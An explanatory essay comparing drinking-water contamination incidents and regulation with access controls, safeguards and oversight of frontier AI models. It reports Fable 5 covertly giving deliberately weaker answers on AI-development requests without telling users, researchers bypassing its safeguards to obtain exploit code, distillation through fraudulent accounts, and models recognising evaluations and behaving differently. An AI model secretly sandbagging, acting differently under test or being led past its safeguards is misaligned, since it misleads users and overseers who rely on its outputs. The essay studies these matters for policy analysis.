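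Dutch researchers had estimated that a resident would swallow less than 10 millilitres of household water a day, mostly as fine spray, compared with 200 millilitres of unboiled tap water. The lighter treatment made sense only if exposure stayed that low.

*Gastroenteritis associated with accidental contamination of drinking water with partially treated water* (Fernandes, Schout and colleagues, 2006) reports that workers connected the household and drinking-water systems during maintenance, for flushing and cleaning. The link was still in place when the household supply went back into operation on 29 November 2001. The household supply had the higher pressure, so its water flowed into the drinking-water pipes. If a tap then carried only household water, a typical resident would have swallowed at least 20 times the amount the researchers had planned for.

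Two residents complained about the smell and taste of the water on 3 December. The water company took samples the next day and found too many coliform bacteria. It told residents on 5 and 6 December to boil their water, and removed the link on 6 December, a week after the accident began. The advice stayed in force until 17 December, after five days of acceptable *E. coli* results.

The contamination reached a little over 900 households. Of the 412 that answered a questionnaire, 54 percent reported at least one person with diarrhoea, compared with 24 percent in a neighbouring area. Illness was more common in households that usually drank more tap water.

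Residents filled in the questionnaire about three weeks later, after a lot of publicity, so some may have overreported their symptoms. A real outbreak is still very likely, because doctors' records show that visits for stomach illness rose on 3 December, two days before the public heard about the accident. The neighbouring area also had a smaller outbreak. People there shared schools and shops with the affected area and could have caught the illness from each other, but Fernandes and colleagues could not rule out that contaminated water had reached them too. The main cause was probably norovirus, which the researchers found in the household water.

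The Dutch authorities banned household water in 2003, except for rainwater used to flush toilets. The accident was only part of the reason. Studies at six sites had examined the health risks, and monitoring at this one found high levels of norovirus in the source water. Better treatment would have made the water safer, even in a mix-up, but it would have made the project uneconomic, because the savings that justified a second grade of water came from treating it less.

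### Unprotected connections in Delray Beach

One forgotten link caused the accident in Leidsche Rijn. The Florida Department of Health's *Civil Penalty Authorization Memo* (2021) describes how the whole system of protection failed in Delray Beach, Florida. The city supplies drinking water to about 68,000 people and also offers recycled water, mainly for irrigation.

On 15 November 2018, installing recycled water at a property on South Ocean created a cross-connection. The city found it 20 days later and told the department that nobody had reported any illness. In January 2020 a customer complained that the city had not notified the public. A city employee then gave the department notes that recorded illness at three nearby addresses. At one of them, the property manager said everyone in the household, including the dog, had stomach trouble. Nobody appears to have counted how many people fell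 ill.

In 2008 the city adopted a cross-connection programme that required it to inspect every new connection. Many areas had received recycled water since 2007, but the city did not inspect them until 2020. Inspectors then found five cross-connections, and 581 properties that had both recycled and drinking water but no backflow preventer on the drinking-water line. The city later admitted to at least 609 such properties, according to Boca Post's *Delray Beach Agrees To Pay $1M To Florida Department Of Health*. It had also failed to colour-code its pipes properly. When the employee asked for a list of backflow preventers, utility staff told her that the contractor had installed them but that no list existed.

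In February 2020 the department ordered a citywide boil-water notice. The city proposed shutting off all its recycled water instead, and the department agreed. A week later the city argued that clean bacterial samples showed it had no cross-connections. The department replied that clean samples were not enough. A cross-connection contaminates drinking water only when pressure pushes recycled water into the drinking water pipes, so a tap that tests clean one day can be unsafe the next. The city had to inspect the properties before it could turn the recycled water back on.

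The City of Delray Beach (2021) agreed to pay the department $1,021,193.90. It had made 1,645 inspections by then.

A mix-up matters less when the two grades are close in quality. In March 2019, runners at a festival in Port Macquarie, Australia, drank recycled water for two days because the council had told the organiser to use the wrong connection point. Nobody reported falling ill, according to the NSW Department of Planning and Environment's *Managing a recycled water cross-connection event* (2022). The treatment plant used reverse osmosis, ultraviolet light and chlorine, so the water was high quality, though not approved for drinking. A backflow preventer would not have helped, because the council's pipes were working as designed.

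### Workspaces, keys and customers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives companies access to a less restricted model. Its closest equivalent to a separate pipe is the workspace, a section of a company's account with its own members and settings. A company that uses Anthropic's developer console must assign this access to a specific workspace other than the default. Anthropic tells companies to put only approved people in that workspace and to keep customer traffic in another.

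Red Team Access covers up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, including every administrator of the account. If a company exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra people. This cutoff is more dependable than Delray Beach's inspection rule because it does not require a visit. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to everyone in the organisation.

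The more users there are, the more likely it is that at least one will lose control of a login. If each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of this in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is about 2.5 percent with 25 users and 7 percent with 75.

Software often connects to a model with an API key, which works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and after that it allows none. Anthropic's console already requires the two higher tiers to turn keys off. Anthropic recommends that a company's software instead prove its identity and receive a temporary pass, so there is no permanent key to steal.

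A key that expires after seven days still gives a thief a long time to use it. If it is stolen at a random point in its life, it works for another three and a half days on average. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and Google's threat researchers have seen criminals run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's AI account in a single day. At $100,000 a day, the charges over three and a half days would come to $350,000.

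Members of the higher tiers must also use company-controlled devices, limit outgoing network connections and carry out background checks. The company attests to these measures, and Anthropic probably cannot check most of them remotely. Such assurances can be mistaken, as they were in Delray Beach, where the staff who gave them mistakenly thought a contractor had done the work.

The program also requires Anthropic to keep members' data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Records matter more here than they do for water, because a person who gets more help from a model than they should has no reason to tell anyone. A resident who gets recycled water from the kitchen tap, by contrast, may notice the smell and complain, as two did in Leidsche Rijn.

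Anthropic has separate rules for approved companies that want to serve customers:

- In a managed service, the company's own staff use the model and review the results. The customer gets only the finished work.
- In a constrained product, customers use software built for defensive work, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Only Defense Access covers this so far.
- Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

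A managed service works much like an air gap, since a staff member stands between the customer and the model, and nothing the customer types reaches the model directly. A constrained product is more like a backflow preventer, since it lets requests through automatically and its safety depends on how well the company built it. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

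These rules date from October. In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. The article relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

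David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people within the 40 or so approved organisations probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also thought that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was that people on an online forum had gained access.

The reports describe people using Mythos Preview on computers they should not have been able to reach, but do not mention a theft of its weights. Anthropic could still lock the group out, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

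Criminals also sell ordinary AI accounts. Google's researchers have found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 percent off, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the first account. Most of these accounts presumably have standard safeguards. But a stolen login gives the buyer its owner's permissions, so one from an approved security firm would be worth far more to an attacker.

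### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

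As written, the order created two tiers of access, in which US citizens could keep using the models and other people could not. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained why sorting users would have been hard. Many people never log in to Anthropic's service. They use a sales tool or coding program that passes their requests to the model, and they sometimes don't know which model it is. If an American company's account sends 1,000 requests in an hour, nothing in them shows which employees typed them or what passports they hold. Knowing the computer's location would not be enough either, because US export law can treat giving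 controlled technology to a foreigner in Chicago as an export. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that such a narrow failure did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Some reports linked the order to fears that a Chinese group would exploit the method, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls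 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that these reports relied on anonymous sources.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them, including federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before Fable 5, the version built for the public. This order makes sense if the user matters as well as the model's capability. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5, and the government could approve them as a group, which nobody could do for Fable 5's users.

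The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which inconveniences honest users everywhere.

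When limits depend on the user but the supplier cannot identify the user, everyone gets the same limit, and a cautious supplier will choose the strictest. A town sets its nitrate limit to protect babies because every home shares the same pipes. OpenAI gives people the teenage version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of their age. In June, Anthropic had to treat all Americans as if they might be foreigners.

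The identity checks that Anthropic introduced in October would only partly solve this problem. An individual can apply for Defense Access with a passport, which shows nationality, or with a driving licence, which usually doesn't. A business registration doesn't show who works for the business. If the government issued the same order today, Anthropic would probably still have to shut out many people it had already verified.

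### Distillation

Account controls govern who can use a model. They do less to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. A developer sends a large number of requests to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then adjusts the parameters of its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely. For each answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

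loss = −ln(probability that the student gives the teacher's answer)

If the student has a 1 percent probability of giving the teacher's answer, the loss is about 4.6. If training raises the probability to 50 percent, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training on millions of answers this way makes the student respond more and more like the teacher, including to requests that were not in the training data.

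Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to competitors distilling another company's models without permission. It accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

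That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach, so checking each account on its own might find nothing wrong. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the earlier example of training a model from scratch. That can be enough because the student does not have to learn language or programming from the teacher's answers, only how a better model uses them.

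In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named the same companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from, and campaigns spread over several providers to avoid detection. The agencies and Anthropic both have an interest in the dispute, but they agree on the main point, that distillers hide among ordinary customers.

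A student model can learn only from the answers it gets. If a classifier blocks requests for exploits, the training data will contain few of them, and the student should learn less about writing them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is weak evidence for this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it came well behind the leading US models in a test of hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap, but Moonshot may also have had less computing power.

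A model trained on another model's outputs does not inherit the classifiers around that model. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks. General programming skill can therefore pass from a guarded model to an unguarded one, even if the most dangerous examples do not.

### Open weights and removal at source

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so account controls like Anthropic's cannot apply to downloaded copies. Someone who runs a model on their own computers needs no workspace or expiring key, and nobody else records what they ask. The developer can ask downloaders to accept a licence, but it cannot see whether they follow it. If someone distils a model with access tiers into a student model and then publishes the student's weights, some of the teacher's capability becomes available to everyone.

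The developer's best remaining way to limit an open-weight model is to change what it learns before release. Similarly, water managers who keep a pesticide out of a river protect every town downstream, including any whose water treatment fails.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company announced the model in October 2026, as fears grew that AI would make hacking easier. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

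The model now fails on 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5 percent, but its success rate is still about nine-tenths of what it was. In water treatment terms, that is a reduction of about 0.05 logs, while a single good treatment step might achieve three. The new model is also far better at hacking than the one it replaced, so the removal offset only a small part of the improvement.

It is hard to remove much more without damaging the model. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as writing or repairing the program, and programmers want the model to have that understanding. A contaminant is easier to remove because the water is still useful without it. Someone who downloads the model could also train it again on hacking material, which is widely available online. It is unclear how much of the lost 9.5 points that would restore.

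Where a developer controls the model, classifiers can do better than this, as they did in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, and the developer can lift them for approved defenders. Removing skills from the model itself affects every user equally. If a hospital's security team and a criminal both download Kimi K3.1 Pro, both get a model without those skills, and Moonshot can't restore them for the hospital alone.

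### What a supplier can take back

Suppliers can recover from some leaks much better than from others.

| Leak | What gets out | What the supplier can do | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-connection | Lower-grade water | Remove the link and flush the pipes | Illness in people who drank it |
| Stolen login | Use of the model | Cancel the login | Answers the thief has saved |
| Distillation | Skills shown in the answers | Close the accounts | The student model |
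| Published weights | The whole model | Stop offering the download | Every copy |

Misdirected water becomes less dangerous as it spreads, because clean water dilutes it. Flushing also works quickly. If each flush replaces nine-tenths of the water in a pipe, three flushes leave a thousandth of the contamination. In Leidsche Rijn, residents could stop boiling their water 11 days after the company removed the link.

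Copying a model, even a thousand times, does not dilute the capabilities of the original or the copies. If Moonshot released a safer version of Kimi, people who preferred the old one would keep it. A distilled model is just as hard to recall, and its owner may never admit where its skills came from.

A copied model can still become less useful to attackers over time. It does not improve unless somebody trains it further, and defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. A bank with a large security team might do this in weeks, while a small water company running old control software might take years.

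## Testing, violations and the power to enforce

US water suppliers mostly test their own water, much as AI developers mostly test their own models. But a supplier has to use government-approved methods, report the results to a regulator and tell its customers when it breaks a rule. AI developers have few such duties under US law.

### How a town tests for nitrate

Federal drinking-water rules cover any system that pipes water to at least 15 connections, or to an average of at least 25 people for 60 days a year, according to EPA's *2025 DC Annual Drinking Water Compliance Report* (2026). A family with its own well is outside the rules and has to arrange its own tests.

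Suppose a small town pumps its water from two wells and has a nitrate limit of 10 mg/L. Once a year, the town takes a sample at every point where water enters its pipes, after any treatment. If a sample reaches half the limit, the town has to test every quarter for at least a year. When it goes back to yearly tests, it must sample in the quarter that gave the highest reading, so it can't pick a season when little fertiliser washes into the ground.

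A certified laboratory must test the sample using a method that EPA has approved for nitrate. To stay certified, the laboratory regularly analyses test samples without knowing how much nitrate they contain, and its results must be within 10 percent of the true value. Two certified laboratories should therefore get nearly the same result from the same water.

If the result is above 10 mg/L, the town has to take a second sample within 24 hours of learning the result, and it has broken the limit if the average of the two is above 10. Readings of 13 and 9 average 11, which is a violation even though the second reading is under the limit, while readings of 12 and 7 average 9.5, which is not a violation. A town that skips the second sample still has to warn the public.

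Sampling where water enters the pipes works for nitrate because nitrate comes from the water source. Lead mostly comes from pipes and fittings in or near people's homes, so suppliers test for it at household taps.

### State regulators and EPA

States do most of the enforcement. Suppliers send their test results to the state, which passes some of the information on to EPA, according to EDGI's *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*. EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America* reports that 49 states, five territories and the Navajo Nation run their own programmes. EPA runs the programmes itself in Wyoming, the District of Columbia and the rest of Indian country.

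EPA also expects inspectors to carry out a full inspection of most community systems every three years and of other systems every five. They look at the water source, treatment, pipes, storage and pumps. They also look at how the supplier monitors its water and reports the results, which provides a periodic check on suppliers that take their own samples.

### Three levels of public notice

A supplier that breaks a rule has to tell the people who drink its water. The deadline depends on how serious the problem is and how quickly it could make someone ill. The table gives examples from eCFR's *Public Notification of Drinking Water Violations* (2000).

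| Level | Deadline | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | 24 hours | Nitrate or *E. coli* above the limit; lead above the action level; an outbreak of disease |
| Tier 2 | 30 days | Most other violations of a limit or a treatment rule |
| Tier 3 | One year | Most missed tests; fluoride above the secondary standard |

Nitrate is in Tier 1 because it can harm a baby within days. A campsite with the state's permission to exceed 10 mg/L must still give a Tier 1 notice.

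The notice must name the contaminant, describe its possible health effects and identify the people most at risk. It must also state whether people should use other water and when the supplier expects to fix the problem. For a Tier 2 notice, a community supplier normally writes to everyone who gets a bill. It must also find a way to reach regular users who don't get one, such as renters, nursing home patients and prisoners.

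A state can sometimes let a supplier exceed a limit. It may grant a variance if the source water is so poor that even the best available treatment will not bring it within the limit, or an exemption if the supplier needs more time. It may not grant either if doing so would create an unreasonable risk to health. A supplier with a variance or exemption must tell its customers within a year and repeat the notice annually. Breaking the terms of either is a Tier 2 violation.

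### How often suppliers break the rules

EPA's latest national figures are for 2023. The table sets them beside those that EPA gave for 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active water systems | 154,106 | 148,541 |
| Systems with any violation | 41,561 (27%) | 40,982 (28%) |
| Systems that broke a health-based standard | 6,863 (4%) | 6,045 (4%) |
| Systems that missed monitoring or reporting | 31,542 (20%) | 29,703 (20%) |

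In 2023, nearly five times as many water systems failed to test or report properly as broke a health-based standard. Some of the missing tests would probably have found contamination, so the 4 percent of systems recorded as breaking a health-based standard is best read as a minimum. That percentage also doesn't show how many people were affected. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* estimates that community systems with a health-based violation served about 22 million Americans in the 2022 fiscal year.

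EPA gives each violation points based on how serious it is and how long it lasts. A water system with 11 points or more becomes a priority for enforcement until it fixes the problem or a regulator takes formal action. In 2023, 5,018 systems reached that level, and 93 percent of them served 3,300 people or fewer.

Regulators took informal action, such as a warning letter, against 27,149 systems and formal action, such as a legal order, against 2,398. The Safe Drinking Water Act allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to roughly $70,000 by 2025. A fine of that size would ruin a village water supplier, and the villagers would have to pay it. This is probably one reason EPA puts so much effort into training and technical help for small suppliers.

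### How Flint's lead samples misled

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to the Flint River to save money and did not treat the water to control corrosion. The water corroded the pipes, and lead got into people's tap water.

Lead levels vary greatly between houses, so a supplier tests many taps and compares the 90th percentile of the readings with EPA's action level, which was then 15 parts per billion. Flint collected 71 samples in the first half of 2015. The eighth-highest reading marked the 90th percentile, and at 18 parts per billion it should have triggered action. State officials then had the city remove two high samples, one because it came from a business and the other because the house had a water filter. The eighth-highest of the remaining 69 readings was 11 parts per billion, so Flint passed.

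The rules gave officials some basis for excluding the two samples, which had raised the result. But officials were lax about many other samples that probably lowered it. The rules also told suppliers to concentrate on homes with lead pipes, and Flint could not show that its samples came from such homes. The city had also told residents to run their taps for several minutes the night before sampling, which can wash lead out.

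Outsiders exposed the problem. Researchers at Virginia Tech tested more than 250 homes that summer and found a 90th percentile for lead well above the action level. A local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, then showed that more young children had high levels of lead in their blood. Flint went back to its old supply in October 2015. EPA can issue an emergency order when a state fails to deal with an imminent danger, but it did not do so until January 2016. Its inspector general later concluded that the agency had enough information to act seven months earlier.

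The episode led to changes in the rules for sampling and public notice. In December 2016 Congress required EPA to warn the public about dangerous lead levels if neither the supplier nor the state does so. In 2021 EPA banned instructions to flush taps the night before a test and tightened the rules on choosing homes with lead pipes for sampling. Suppliers must now issue a Tier 1 notice when lead exceeds the action level. In October 2024 EPA lowered the action level to 10 parts per billion and gave most suppliers about ten years to replace their lead pipes.

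An AI developer could mislead people in the same way by choosing which tests to count. Anyone in Flint could send a water sample to a laboratory. Outsiders can likewise test Fable, but they need Anthropic's approval to test Mythos, and they cannot test unreleased models at all.

### Testing AI models without an agreed method

AI developers test their own models. Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, also test some models by agreement with the companies.

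CAISI and the UK institute both examined the safeguards on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", while the UK institute made progress in a brief test towards bypassing them across the board. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because safeguards can be far better than any before them and still have a weakness. But nobody can compare the findings on one scale, as a regulator could compare two laboratories' nitrate readings. "Extraordinarily strong" also has no pass mark behind it, and Anthropic, which reported that judgement, made the safeguards.

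AI has no agreed reference method for measuring a dangerous capability or the strength of a safeguard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has taken a step towards one. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping the data private should stop developers from training a model on the answers. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others towards a common measure, a draft scale for rating safeguard failures.

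EPA can publish its nitrate testing methods in full because publishing them does not change how nitrate responds to the test. AI models, however, increasingly identify evaluations as possible tests and may behave differently as a result.

Testers therefore have good reason to keep some material secret, but secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to check their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". The testing of nitrate laboratories suggests a partial answer, since the laboratories do not know what is in their test samples, but the method and the 10 percent margin are public.

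### The limits that Fable 5's users could not see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the system deliberately gave weaker answers to requests it detected as related to building cutting-edge AI, such as work on the infrastructure for training large models. It did not tell users, who had no way to notice. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

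AI researchers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for everyone else's. Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. By the next day it had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

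Under the promise, the restriction stayed and only the notice to users changed. Anthropic already told users when it sent their cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model, so it had evidently decided that it could be open about restrictions on the most dangerous subjects. That weakens the best argument for secrecy, which is that a visible refusal shows an attacker what to reword.

A hidden limit can also mislead researchers. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that the idea was bad or publish an underestimate of Fable's ability.

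The nearest equivalent in water law is probably a variance, which lets a supplier knowingly provide water that misses a limit. The supplier has a year to tell its customers, which is slow, but the notice has to reach them. A paragraph in a system card is public but unlikely to reach the people it affects.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

EPA must publish a proposed limit, take public comments and respond to the main ones before it makes the limit final. Opponents can then challenge it in a federal appeals court, as water utilities did with the PFAS limits. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to review each standard at least once every six years. It also lets members of the public sue a supplier that breaks the rules, or EPA if it neglects a duty under the Act.

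Anthropic writes the rules of its Cyber Verification Program, judges the applications, watches for misuse and decides whom to remove. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The published rules describe no hearing before a member loses access and no appeal to anyone outside the company.

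Suppose Anthropic's monitoring mistakes a penetration-testing firm's work for a real attack, and the firm loses its access halfway through a contract. If the firm can reapply on the same terms as a rejected applicant, it will wait seven days and then probably more than two weeks for a new review, and it might lose the client in that time.

Under its programme, Anthropic polices its own customers. This makes some sense, because Anthropic can see what its users do and the public cannot. But it also means that Anthropic decides whether a large customer or a rival has broken the rules, even though it is under commercial pressure to keep the one and hinder the other.

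### The US government's growing part

The government has become more involved since June, mostly without binding rules. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

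The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can choose those partners together. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. It directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so a small water supplier could benefit.

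The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed how it would score the tests or when companies would start using the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

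There is good reason to keep the test questions classified, since they may reveal how to attack real systems. It is harder to see why the whole framework has to be secret. A water supplier can look up its limit, the approved methods and the penalty, but a small AI developer cannot find out what score would make its model a covered model unless the government chooses to share it.

The government has also influenced access through requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but that same month the government had used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models offline. When it lifted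 the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them.

Officials have a more regular role in the joint reviews for Specialized Access, Anthropic's most permissive tier. The published rules do not specify who has the final say, so a power company that was rejected would not know whether to complain to Anthropic or to a federal agency.

Government testing may also be getting less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US testing centre (now apparently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. AI companies and the public have less reason to trust a test if the testers answer to politicians.

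### Two proposals for a federal law

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a system with several features of drinking-water law. A new official in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements after public comment. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents, and the largest would have to hire a government-licensed outside evaluator. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

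The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Anthropic circulated a different draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. Both proposals would cover disasters that cause about $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. They differ mainly in who could act and how easily. The table draws on the summary from Trahan's office, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

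| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce Department writes them | None, and no power to write them later |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary orders it | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| State laws on catastrophic AI risk | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model |

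Critics argued that Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft would require a court to consider how an order might harm the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators without licences to compete by offering the easiest and cheapest audits.

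Water suppliers also pay the laboratories that test their samples. This works reasonably well because every certified laboratory has to use an approved method, so a cheap laboratory cannot offer an easier test. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators without prescribing a test method. Fathom, which supports the bill, considers this a strength because AI changes faster than lawmakers can rewrite a test and competing evaluators could improve their techniques. But two licensed evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a loose standard.

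The bill's other weakness is money and staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill gives nearly all its duties to the new official but says very little about setting up the office. An earlier draft law authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. Flint's water was contaminated even though the city had both a state and a federal regulator, so creating a regulator is not enough.

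Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. In June, after the export controls, Anthropic had called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to every leading developer. The draft went much further than involving a judge, which a company that the government had just shut down without a hearing would understandably want.

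Congress has passed neither proposal. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after 23 July, when the House sent it to two committees.

### Company discretion and public rules

Speed is the best argument for leaving access decisions to developers, because an attacker who has a way past a model's safeguards can use it until someone blocks it. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Public rules take much longer to change. EPA proposed in May 1999 to cut the deadline for urgent water notices from 72 hours to 24, published the final rule a year later, and gave most states until May 2002, three years after the proposal, to apply it.

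The other argument is secrecy. A developer that published exactly what its classifiers look for would help attackers avoid them, and it could not reasonably invite public comment on a weakness it had not yet fixed.

Neither argument covers every decision, though. A developer has to change a classifier quickly and quietly, but it can publish the conditions for joining a tier, as Anthropic and OpenAI largely do. An outside panel could also hear a rejected firm's appeal without leaking anything about an attack. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove sensitive details from public reports while showing their evaluators the full versions. Emergency orders can deal with much of the speed problem, provided they expire and someone can challenge them.

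Public rules would also make decisions more consistent. Today a security firm can pass one company's review and fail another's on the same evidence. Rules would matter most where a developer has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, unlike a water company, can compete with its customers. It sells models to other AI developers, and its hidden limit on Fable 5 affected people doing the same kind of research as its own staff.

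Many Flint residents drank contaminated water for more than a year despite public rules. But those rules included a published limit and a published way of measuring it, and outsiders used both to show that the official result was wrong. A firm that loses its place in Anthropic's programme can point to the published conditions, but only Anthropic will judge whether the firm met them.
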